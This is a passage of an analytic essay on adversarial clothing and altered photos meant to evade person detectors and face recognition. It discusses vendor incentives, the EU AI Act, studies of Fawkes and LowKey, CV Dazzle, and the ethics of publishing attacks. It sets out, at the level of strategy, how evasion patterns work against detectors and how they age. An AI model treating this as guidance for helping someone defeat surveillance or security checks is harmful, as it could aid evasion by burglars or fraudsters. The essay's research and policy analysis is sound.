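Vendors had a much stronger incentive to handle masks, however, than they have to handle adversarial clothing. Masks are not adversarial, and in 2020 a large share of the public wore them, so software that failed on masked faces failed for ordinary paying customers. Hardly anyone wears adversarial clothing. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 does, and hardening makes a detector miss one more ordinary person in every 1,000. The vendor would miss about 100 more ordinary people for each additional wearer it detected. Unless these garments become common or a customer complains, a vendor may reasonably decide to leave its model unchanged.

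### What European law will require

The law could give vendors a reason to resist known patterns even though the market doesn't. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that fits an adversarial shirt well.

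The article sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't prescribe a defence. The wording "where appropriate" also lets a provider argue that printed clothing is too rare a threat to justify much effort.

The duty also doesn't cover every security camera. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces of people in a street against a watchlist. Software that only draws boxes around people and counts them doesn't identify anyone, so it probably falls outside that category, though it could count as high-risk for another reason. Adversarial clothing affects this kind of software most, so its vendors may have no duty to make it resistant.

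The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempted systems already on the market unless their design later changed significantly, and gave those meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

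### Getting a new model onto old cameras

A hardened model only helps once it is running on the installed system, and how hard it is to put it there depends partly on where detection takes place. The Blaze reports that Flock's servers identify the plate number and the type of vehicle, while the camera itself detects people. Flock can update the software on its servers once for all its customers, but it has to send a new person detector to every camera.

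Flock's cameras can receive updates, and adversarial training would add nothing to their workload. Running a second detector or processing a set of masked copies of each image would be harder, because the cameras' processor is similar to a midrange phone's. The camera that hackers copied had already run out of storage and logged tens of thousands of related errors, accompanied by crashes and reboots.

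Fixes can also be slow to arrive. *Has Flock Been Hacked?*, published by Have I Been Flocked, a site critical of Flock, says that security flaws reported to the company in February 2025 were still present in November. Those flaws did not involve recognition, and a new model file may be easier to send out than an operating system repair. Cameras may never get either kind of update if their maker has closed or stopped supporting them.

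Whether a customer is entitled to newer models depends on the contract. Centrum.cz reports that a 2025 traffic camera contract from the Czech state enterprise CENDIS provides for regular updates to the recognition algorithms. A shop that bought its cameras outright may have no such agreement. Customers who do get updates may have to adjust the confidence threshold, because a new model can score the same scene differently, and the old threshold may then produce too many false alarms or too many misses.

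## Must an evader defeat models that do not exist yet?

A garment's pattern is fixed, but the vendor can replace the detector at any time. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that a fixed alteration will eventually fail against models that keep changing. The paper is about altered photos that people post online, and only part of its argument applies to clothes.

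### The argument about posted photos

Some companies copy named photos from the web and use them to recognise people in new pictures, including those from security cameras. Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a person's photos before she posts them. The changes shift each photo's embedding away from her real one, so an ordinary picture taken later should match somebody else. Its developers, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), reported 100% success against face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. LowKey, a similar program, followed in January 2021.

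The argument against these programs has five premises:

1. The user alters a photo once, before posting it. After a company has copied it, she can't change the copy.
2. The company chooses its model afterwards, and can choose again whenever a better one appears.
3. Faces change slowly. A model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can reliably recognise them at 30, so old copies stay useful for years.
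4. The company can run the program itself, because the developers have to make it public for ordinary people to use. The user can't run the company's model.
5. Face recognition will keep improving.

The alteration therefore has to work against every model the company might adopt while the user's face remains recognisable. Updating Fawkes doesn't protect photos the company already has, and the company can ignore her newer photos until it has a model that can recognise her in them. For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that there can be no arms race and call for legislation instead.

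The company could win without running the program, which would only save it from waiting for future models. But the argument depends on a forecast that those models will resist old alterations.

### A company that adapts

The team tested both programs on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, they treated one celebrity as the user and altered all the photos in her "posted" set. They then tested whether a model could recognise her in unaltered pictures. A standard model called WebFace got 55% to 77% of these wrong, depending on the program, compared with 8% for people whose posted photos were unaltered.

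To simulate a company that adapts, the team ran the programs on photos of 265 other celebrities and trained WebFace to recognise each celebrity with and without the alterations. Error rates for the users fell to between 5% and 8%, according to *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR blog post about the paper.

The Fawkes team had said this would not work. UChicago CS quotes Zhao, one of the developers, as saying that training on altered photos would corrupt a company's model, because the company couldn't tell which of a person's photos were altered. The adaptive company avoids this problem by altering the training photos itself.

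The team also trained software to detect altered photos, and it found 99.8% of them. Software trained only on Fawkes photos detected LowKey photos almost as well, but software trained only on LowKey photos detected only 44% of Fawkes photos.

### A company that only waits

The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one model, the WebFace model it was computed on. An April 2021 update raised the error rate of the model it was computed on to 100% and fooled several older models, but it failed against MagFace and a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the team had adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the adapted CLIP. Switching to the updated Fawkes didn't protect earlier users. When half of a person's photos had the old alteration and half had the new one, the error rate of the model the update was computed on fell from 100% to 6%.

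These results are weaker evidence than they look that waiting for newer models defeats an attack. MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The failures show that the attacks transfer poorly to a different kind of model, but those models weren't really newer than the attacks. The original Fawkes does predate MagFace, but it had already failed against older models.

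The team also had to blend its adapted CLIP with the original to keep most of CLIP's resistance. The blend had an error rate of 16% with LowKey and about 8% without it. If the team chose the proportions by testing them against LowKey, a company that was only waiting for a better model couldn't have chosen them that way.

A separate experiment on naming objects in pictures tests the effect of time more directly. Researchers altered pictures to fool four networks that were state of the art in 2015, then tested later networks on the same pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network named correctly.

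| Network | Year | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76 | 8 |
| Dual Path Network-107 | 2017 | 80 | 25 |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85 | 49 |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | 2019 | 79 | 29 |
| ResNeSt-101 | 2020 | 79 | 38 |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83 | 57 |

The alterations lost much of their effect within five years, although nobody had trained these networks to resist them. The decline wasn't steady, since the 2018 network resisted them better than the 2019 one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the attack "near-ineffective" on later models, but that is an overstatement, because it still lowered the best model's score by 26 points.

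For object detectors, the nearest evidence comes from *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), which tested 280 patches on 28 models. The more recent YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 resisted the patches best. The larger versions of these two were also the best surrogates, so newer models also help someone designing a new pattern, though they don't improve a shirt that is already printed.

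One commercial case comes from *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications* (Janssen and Carton, 2021). In January 2021, Janssen and Carton trained Microsoft's Azure service on 70 altered photos of one of them, along with pictures of 40 other people. Azure then recognised him in all 31 unaltered test photos, however strongly the training photos had been altered. The strongest setting only lowered Azure's average confidence from 96.6% to 79.3%.

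On 28 January the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had changed the model behind its Azure service, apparently training it to resist Fawkes. Emily Wenger, a Fawkes developer, later sounded less sure of the cause. NDTV quotes her as saying, "We don't know what happened," and reports that an update to Fawkes fooled Azure again. Janssen and Carton compare altered photos to encrypted messages that someone stores until they can break the code.

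### One pattern for every model

The statement "for every model, some pattern fools it" sounds much like "some pattern fools every model", but the second claim is far stronger. Carlini, in *A Last-Minute Keynote Talk for DLS*, presents the failure of altered photos as a matter of the order of these quantifiers. With $f$ for a model and $p$ for a pattern, the mistake is to infer the right-hand statement from the left-hand one:

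$$\forall f\ \exists p:\ p \text{ fools } f \qquad\not\Rightarrow\qquad \exists p\ \forall f:\ p \text{ fools } f$$

Most successful attacks are evidence that every model can be fooled by some attack, which doesn't mean that a single attack can fool every model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that even CLIP remains vulnerable to a new attack aimed at it. Swearingen's noRecognition patterns are the same kind of evidence, since no single pattern reliably fools all eleven of his targets.

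An evader could compute a pattern against several models at once, but only if those models already exist. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024) reports a high success rate for altered photos against unknown face recognition models. A model unknown to the user can still exist when the researchers run their test, so the result isn't evidence about models built later.

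The evader could instead guess at the vendor's next model by hardening a detector herself, then compute a pattern to fool it. But that pattern might work less well against the model in use today, as happened in some of the tests in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*.

### Stored footage and live alerts

The argument that an evader must defeat future models applies best to stored footage, which an operator can run through a newer detector when the wearer can no longer change the pattern. This is an inference from how recorders work, not a documented police practice.

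Even here, the comparison with posted photos is imperfect, because those come with names and a new detection in old footage shows only that somebody was there. To identify the wearer, the operator still needs her face or some other cue. Operators also delete footage. If a vendor updates its detector every 90 days and the operator keeps video for 30, a given recording has a one in three chance of still being stored when an update arrives.

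Timing is also a problem for tools against face recognition. *SoK* (2021), a survey of 30 such tools, calls those that work at the moment of capture, such as patterned glasses, "one-time protection", because an operator may later add the same picture to the reference database. It finds that no existing tool gives strong protection against systems that keep evolving.

For a live alert, only the model running at that moment matters. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude this case from their argument and say that it favours the attacker, because the defender has to commit to a defence before the attacker responds. An evader needs only one shirt that fools the current model, and she can wear a different one next month, so the vendor needs a model that resists every shirt.

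A pedestrian chooses what to wear after the vendor has chosen its defence, but this would help her only if she knew something about that defence, which she does not. The vendor may also have updated the camera since she bought the shirt.

### How long might a pattern last?

Suppose a pattern works on today's detector and has a 70% chance of surviving each update, independent of the other updates. If the detector is updated quarterly, the pattern has a 24% chance of still working after one year (0.7⁴) and a 6% chance after two years (0.7⁸). The 70% is invented, and the results depend heavily on it.

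| Chance of surviving one update | After four updates | After eight updates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 24% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% |

The 6% figure also assumes that a pattern's chance of surviving each update is independent of the earlier ones. Suppose instead that half of all patterns exploit a lasting weakness and have a 95% chance of surviving each update, while the other half exploit a quirk and have a 45% chance. The average for the first update is still 70%, but 33% of patterns survive eight updates, because those left after the first few are mostly the durable kind. An evader would need to know which kind she has to estimate how long it will last.

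Nobody outside the vendors can estimate a pattern's real chances of surviving an update. That would require testing a set of patterns on successive versions of the same commercial detector, and vendors don't publish such results. The networks in the table of altered pictures are poor substitutes because they differ in design, while a routine update may only retrain an existing model on more footage. A vendor may also change nothing for months and then replace the whole design. "Survival" is a simplification too, since a pattern's success rate might fall from 80% to 50% without reaching zero.

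### What happened to CV Dazzle

An art project from 2010 is a rare example of how an anti-surveillance design ages. In *CV Dazzle*, Harvey describes the makeup and hairstyles he created for his master's thesis at New York University to hide faces from Viola-Jones, then a widely used face detector. Viola-Jones checked patches of light and dark in 20 to 25 stages, relying on features such as dark eye sockets and a symmetrical face. Harvey's looks reversed some of this shading with makeup and covered parts of the face with hair.

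Harvey tested five looks on four versions of the detector, three for frontal faces and one for profiles. All of them worked, except that the first look failed against the profile version. The tests used still photographs with lighting like a passport photo's, and he warns that other light would change the results.

Harvey estimates that security systems stopped using the detector between about 2013 and 2016, three to six years after his first look appeared. The fifth appeared in *The New York Times* in December 2013, when some systems may already have replaced the detector. Face recognition systems now use neural networks. Harvey doesn't suggest that vendors switched because of his makeup, so the looks seem to have become obsolete without vendors trying to defeat them. He has advised against all five since 2016 and writes that their "window has passed". In 2020 he presented two new looks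 aimed at neural networks.

Harvey also insists that CV Dazzle is a technique and not a particular pattern. He can be right even though every individual look eventually stops working, because the technique may produce a new look for each new detector and doesn't need one look that works on all of them.

Evading current models has also become harder. Harvey's later HyperFace textile was covered in false faces aimed at the same detector. Harvey explains in *HyperFace* that fooling one version of that detector used to mean fooling it everywhere, because so many systems shared it, but that this no longer holds for neural networks. He never sold the pattern, because its value as camouflage was temporary.

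### Patterns that exist in one copy

According to Harvey, the best look is unique to its wearer and never repeated. A vendor can't copy a pattern into its training pictures if nobody publishes it or wears it twice. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider the same idea for photos. If each user's alteration depended on a secret random choice, training on one user's photos might not help against another's. They say existing programs don't achieve this and that designing one that does is an open problem. Such a program also wouldn't stop a company that waits for a better model.

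A one-off garment protects against a vendor that trains only on known designs. It protects less if the vendor can run the program that generated its pattern, because the vendor can then produce thousands of similar patterns and train on those. The software that learned to spot photos altered by Fawkes also recognised those altered by LowKey, which suggests that different programs can leave similar traces.

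A unique shirt also has no test history. If 50 people own the same shirt and a camera detects several of them, the others may hear about it. The owner of a unique shirt can learn from other people's failures only if different patterns tend to fail together, in which case uniqueness gives her little protection.

### Finding out that a pattern has failed

Users of Fawkes can't tell whether it worked on the company that copied their photos. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) suggests uploading an original and an altered photo to a chatbot as a simple check, but this tests only the current version of that chatbot. Janssen and Carton could discover Azure's resistance because Microsoft lets customers submit pictures and see the results. Pedestrians have no similar way to test street cameras, and operators have no reason to announce updates.

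Vendors also lack feedback, because a detector that misses someone usually leaves no record of the miss. A vendor may therefore never learn that a private pattern works, which helps the evader because the vendor won't train against a problem it hasn't noticed. But the miss also matters little to the vendor, since it is only one pedestrian among thousands.

The evader's mistake can have far worse consequences. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that Rachele Didero of Cap_able imagines people wearing the label's cheaper jersey top at protests. She cites reports that Hungary used face recognition against people at Budapest Pride, and says the work carries "pressure" and responsibility. A torso pattern wouldn't stop a face search, but suppose the only danger at a march is a system that depends on a person detector.

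In this invented example, a woman wears a jersey that hid its wearer on 97% of visits when last tested. The detector's vendor has since issued one update, which the pattern had a 70% chance of surviving. If a pattern that doesn't survive gives no protection, her chance of going undetected is 68% (0.97 × 0.7). She believes her risk of being detected is 3%, but it is 32%. If she would have stayed at home had she known this, the jersey has put her in more danger than having no jersey would have. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make the same objection to Fawkes, which may persuade cautious people to post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

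The wearer's arrest might be the first sign that the pattern no longer works. Even then, she may not learn what went wrong, because the police could have found her through her face, her phone or a friend.

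## Does publishing attacks help evaders or vendors more?

When a research team publishes a pattern that hides people from a detector, the people who want to wear it and the vendor that wants to detect them can read the same paper. The argument that the vendor gains more has three premises:

1. The vendor can change its detector after publication, but nobody can change a shirt that is already printed.
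2. The vendor has the target model, footage and engineers, so it can test the pattern within hours, which a wearer can't.
3. Publication tells the vendor about a weakness for free. Without it, the vendor might have had to pay someone to look for the weakness, or might never have noticed it.

If all three premises are true, the vendor can soon make the pattern useless and end up with a better detector. But vendors have little commercial reason to retrain against clothes that hardly anyone wears, and if they don't, only the wearers benefit.

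The argument that dissidents gain more also has three premises:

1. Computing a pattern takes skills and hardware that few protesters have. If researchers kept their methods private, governments and large companies could still develop such attacks, but protesters couldn't.
2. A public demonstration that a system fails gives courts, journalists and voters a reason to distrust it, even if nobody ever wears the pattern.
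3. Other people can check a published claim before someone relies on it.

The second premise is weaker in court than it seems. A defendant whom a camera has identified needs proof that the camera confuses one person with another, and proof that it misses people in adversarial clothing helps her little. Some attacks cause such confusion, but a prosecutor can reply that nobody near her was wearing an adversarial pattern. Proof of missed detections should matter more to a city council deciding whether to buy the cameras, although the council might respond by asking for a better detector.

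The third premise matters because relying on a pattern that doesn't work can be dangerous for an evader. Schneier writes of adversarial clothing, "I don't want people to mistakenly rely on this stuff." But outsiders can check whether a pattern works only if they have it, or enough detail to rebuild it, and then the vendor has it too.

### When publication favours the attacker

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare these arguments. They ask whether publishing AI research gives more help to "attackers", who would misuse it, or "defenders", who try to prevent the misuse. For each group, they consider whether its members would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. For defenders, they also consider how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to put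 in place everywhere.

The paper's example of knowledge that favours defenders is a flaw in ordinary software. Programmers can often fix it completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. The paper's contrasting example is a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which meant changing locks by hand. Shevlane and Dafoe think much misuse of AI is closer to the master-key case because it exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases".

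That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to adversarial clothing. A pattern exploits software that a vendor can retrain, so it is closer to the software flaw than to the voice on the telephone. But retraining is a less complete fix than correcting a software flaw. The hardened detector in *PBCAT* resisted old patches much better than patches recomputed against it. The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to a published pattern.

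| Question | Evaders | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Would they have had the knowledge anyway? | Usually not | Large vendors probably, small ones perhaps not |
| Can they apply it? | A finished pattern, yes; a method, only with technical skill | Yes, and they can test it on the real target |
| Is there an effective response to the other side? | A new pattern, if they learn that the old one has failed | Retraining, which works best against known patterns |
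| How easily does the response spread? | Every wearer needs a new garment | The vendor updates its servers, or every camera |

Shevlane and Dafoe use "attacker" for someone who causes harm, but in surveillance the harm can come from the system's operator. If a government uses a person detector to pick out peaceful protesters, a fix that their framework counts as a benefit is a loss for the people being watched. If the wearer is a burglar, the label "attacker" fits. The framework can help show who gains from publication, but whether that gain is good depends on how the system is used.

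According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who these people are depends on what the researchers release. Anyone who can pay a printer can use a finished pattern, while code is useful to a hobbyist with some programming skill. A written method alone is useful mainly to engineers who can rebuild the program from it. A large vendor employs such engineers, so withholding the code only slows the vendor down, but it may prevent a protester from using the attack at all.

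Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what publication rule the whole field should follow. They reject the common excuse that one paper makes no difference because somebody else would soon publish the same thing. For adversarial clothing, the best rule may differ for methods and finished patterns. If nobody published methods, vendors could still pay for attacks in private, and evaders would have almost nothing. If researchers published methods but not finished patterns, a designer could compute a new pattern that no vendor had seen. This would reduce the vendors' advantage but not remove it, because adversarial training needs only the general method.

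### Who takes up the research

Companies that run face recognition already pay people to attack it. KrASIA's *Companies are hacking facial recognition to make it safer* describes Qingfei Technologies, a Beijing firm that makes lifelike 3D-printed faces to test whether software accepts them as real. Its marketing chief lists mobile payment companies, phone makers and public security systems among its clients. These clients learn about weaknesses without waiting for someone to publish them. The article adds that many other companies test their own products and that nobody verifies their claims. This lack of verification is a reason to want public attacks as well.

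The largest study of how research reaches surveillance products, *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew et al., 2023), covers computer vision as a whole. It traced papers to later patents. Most papers with such patents fed into surveillance patents, which numbered more than 11,000. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents grew more than five-fold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

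*Nature* published the final version of the study in 2025. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that the study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. According to Nature Asia (2025), 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in a random sample extracted data about people, and the United States and China produced by far the most papers that led to surveillance patents.

This supports the view that companies read academic work and use it for surveillance. It is weaker evidence about adversarial patterns, because papers on improving person detection are much more obviously useful to a camera maker than papers on defeating it. A patent also isn't proof that anyone built the product. And the five-fold growth is in the number of papers, which would rise as the field grew even if the share used for surveillance stayed the same.

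InvisDefense, a coat designed by four graduate students at Wuhan University, is a more direct example. It has a printed pattern for daytime and heating or cooling elements for thermal cameras. It won a first prize in a Huawei-sponsored cybersecurity contest, held on 27 November 2022 according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Students Invent AI ‘Invisibility Cloak’*.

The coat's designers described it as both a privacy product and a way to improve surveillance. Wei Hui, who wrote the main algorithm, said in VICE's *Chinese Students Invent Coat That Makes People Invisible to AI Security Cameras* that the team wanted to protect people's privacy and to "stimulate the development of existing machine vision technology" by finding its loopholes. Their supervisor, Wang Zheng, told Wuhan University (2023) that the coat would probably contribute to China's national defence and that its civilian value lay in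 making AI models more secure. In the South China Morning Post's *How Chinese students came up with an ‘invisibility cloak’*, the team suggested that researchers use its algorithms to improve current models.

The coat reportedly reduced the accuracy of pedestrian detection by 57%. VICE writes that the students tested it on campus security cameras, but Wuhan University says only that they tried it on campus. Neither account names the detector or gives the number of wearers, so the figure doesn't show that the coat defeated a commercial product. Neither account reports that a vendor used the algorithm. An institution rewarded the attack partly as a way to improve detection, but the contest doesn't show that detection improved.

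RealAI, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, has demonstrated attacks and also sold protection against them. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) describes a January 2021 test in which the team used a photo of a phone's owner to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes, then stuck the print to a pair of glasses. A tester wearing them unlocked 19 of 20 phones within 15 minutes, all except an iPhone 11. The team also got past the face checks in some government and financial apps.

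RealAI warned that such attacks would become much easier if somebody maliciously released the algorithm, and it recommended that face recognition apps add software to detect adversarial patterns. The company said in Sixth Tone's *China Has a Problem With AI Fraud* that its first products protected banks, mobile networks and technology firms from deepfakes, which are convincing fake pictures or recordings of a person. The article doesn't say that these products stop the glasses.

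The glasses also show why one publication rule won't suit every attack. They let a thief pass as a phone's owner, so a fix protects the owner, and withholding the code is easy to defend. A pattern that hides a protester from a police camera uses much the same mathematics, but fixing the weakness it exploits helps the police.

Researchers who describe a garment as privacy protection may work for institutions with other interests. Long and colleagues present their heated T-shirt as a defence against AI surveillance, but the lead author works at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Armies could also use clothing that hides people from visible-light and thermal cameras, though that doesn't prove the stated purpose is false.

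### What researchers think attacks are for

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that security researchers usually take the operator's side without saying so. A face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and researchers usually call both attackers. They quote a US military research agency's goal of making machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived", and ask who it should be safe from.

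They also describe how hardening might make surveillance more intrusive. Protesters put on masks, so the state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces. Protesters turn to adversarial clothing, and the state responds with a toolkit published by the Chinese company Baidu. When protesters try adversarial glasses, the state switches from face recognition to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk.

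The sequence is hypothetical, and its last step is the least certain because a state might adopt gait recognition for its ability to work at a distance, whether or not anyone evades its cameras. The Baidu step is more useful for the publication debate because it shows that publishing a defence can hurt evaders as directly as publishing an attack can help them.

The paper makes four proposals, which draw on efforts to control commercial spyware:

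1. Vendors should commit to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights.
2. They should refuse customers with poor human rights records, and should not help any customer harden a system against people such as peaceful protesters.
3. They should build in safeguards, such as logs of how a system is used and attacked, or software that disables itself when someone misuses it.
4. Engineers should ask how customers will use the products they secure.

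The second proposal is hard to carry out if a vendor ships the same model to every customer, because hardening the detector for warehouses also hardens it for the police. The vendor would have to refuse to sell to the police or maintain a weaker version for them. The logs in the third proposal could help a court or regulator, but a detailed record of attacks would also give the vendor examples to train on. Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary measures have had limited success in preventing abuses of spyware.

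A year later, *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) looked for evidence of the field's values in papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2020, NeurIPS had required authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their work. Of the 91 papers the team found on adversarial attacks and defences, 88 included one.

| View expressed in the statement | Yes | No | Unclear |
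|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good in itself, whatever the system does | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

Only 13 of the 88 statements mentioned any harm to society other than security problems. Military funding supported 32 of the 91 papers, and industry supported 28. Albert and colleagues conclude that most of these researchers see securing systems as the goal and so find it hard to consider attacks useful in themselves. If so, the field will tend to publish attacks in forms that help people build defences, which favours vendors.

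But the statements are weak evidence of what researchers believe. The conference required authors to write them, and 58 of the 88 mainly repeated their papers' conclusions. Someone who wrote that robustness is good may have been thinking of self-driving cars, one of the most common examples, rather than police cameras. The study's four authors also devised the categories and did all the coding, although at least two of them read each paper.

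Some authors ask researchers to rethink the field's goals and treat attacks as tools for contesting harmful systems, or for checking whether they are biased or use photos without consent. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) tries to establish a research field along these lines. Its definition covers any attack "motivated by legitimate human rights or humanitarian social good", provided the work introduces no new kinds of harm to society. The second condition is hard to meet for clothing, because even a researcher with good motives can't control who prints the pattern.

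### Holding part of the work back

Researchers can also publish some of their work and withhold the rest, as Swearingen does by keeping noRecognition's strongest patterns private. This addresses the vendor's first advantage, since the company can't retrain against a pattern it has never seen.

If a designer keeps the patterns secret, nobody else can check how well they work. According to Fast Company Middle East, Swearingen's crowdfunding campaign asked for $5,000 and raised more than $40,000, all from backers who had to take his word for it. An independent laboratory could test a secret pattern under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the success rate, the camera model and the software version. Buyers would have to trust the laboratory, and the next software update could make the result outdated. A pattern also doesn't stay completely secret once someone wears it, because every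 camera that records the garment has a picture of it.

Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, suggests in The Week that governments might ban adversarial clothing if it "genuinely proved effective". A ban wouldn't require retraining detectors and would cover secret patterns too, though police would need some way to tell an adversarial print from an ordinary one.

Publishing the method without any patterns lets other researchers check whether the general approach works, but not confirm the success rate of a particular shirt. The method alone is of little use to people who can't write software, though that may not stay true for long. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper published without code often leads to further work that makes the method easier to apply.

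If the people at risk are the ones on camera, a third option is for researchers to tell a group likely to face the system, such as protest organisers, before publishing the attack. The usual practice in computer security is to warn the vendor before the public, which makes sense when a flaw endangers the software's users. For example, when researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong found flaws in face recognition software for phones, they contacted the software companies.

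Early disclosure lets the group use the pattern before the vendor sees it, but a secret is harder to keep as more people learn it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 people and 87% with 200. The researchers must also choose whom to trust, and may leave out people in more danger than the ones they know. If only one group has the pattern, wearing it can identify someone as a member. The group would also be relying on a result that few outsiders had checked, and its members face the greatest danger if the result is wrong.

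### Measuring who gains

How much publication helps wearers depends heavily on how quickly the vendor responds. In a hypothetical example, a published pattern works on a city's cameras, and people start wearing it 30 days later and stop after a year. The vendor's fix makes the pattern useless, but the wearers don't hear about it.

| Day the fix reaches the cameras | Days of protection | Days of misplaced trust |
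|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 335 |
| 90 | 60 | 275 |
| 180 | 150 | 185 |
| 365 | 335 | 0 |

If vendors take a year to fix a published attack, wearers are protected for that year, but if the fix arrives within a month, publication gives them only false confidence. The closest real cases involve other problems, and the speed of improvement varied. Face recognition improved greatly on masked faces within about eight months, but the security flaws reported to Flock were still there after nine months.

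A research group could measure how publishing adversarial clothing patterns affects their success rate. It would compute a set of similar patterns, publish a random half, and test all of them on the same camera before and after each update. Suppose the published patterns' average success rate falls from 60% to 20%, while the private patterns' rate falls from 60% to 45%. Routine improvement would then account for about 15 points of the published patterns' drop, and publication for the other 25. If both rates fell equally, withholding patterns would have had no benefit. The test would measure only the effect of publishing the patterns, not the general method, because a vendor that trained against the method could weaken the private patterns too.

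Patents are an easier source of data. Someone could repeat Kalluri and Agnew's analysis using only papers about adversarial patches, and count how many led to patents for hardened detectors and how many led to patents for clothing. This would show which side files patents based on the research, but it would miss protesters, because they don't patent their clothing.

Evidence about protesters would have to come from records of how many people wore a published pattern, which systems they passed, and whether the software detected them. It would also matter whether they would have attended the protest without the garment. Court files could show cases in which police identified a wearer, but a successful evasion leaves no court file, so these records would make the clothes seem less effective than they are. Activists' accounts could be biased the other way if people assume the shirt worked whenever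 nothing happened to them. A researcher could reduce both biases by recruiting wearers before an event and comparing their accounts with the system's logs, if the operator agreed to release them.
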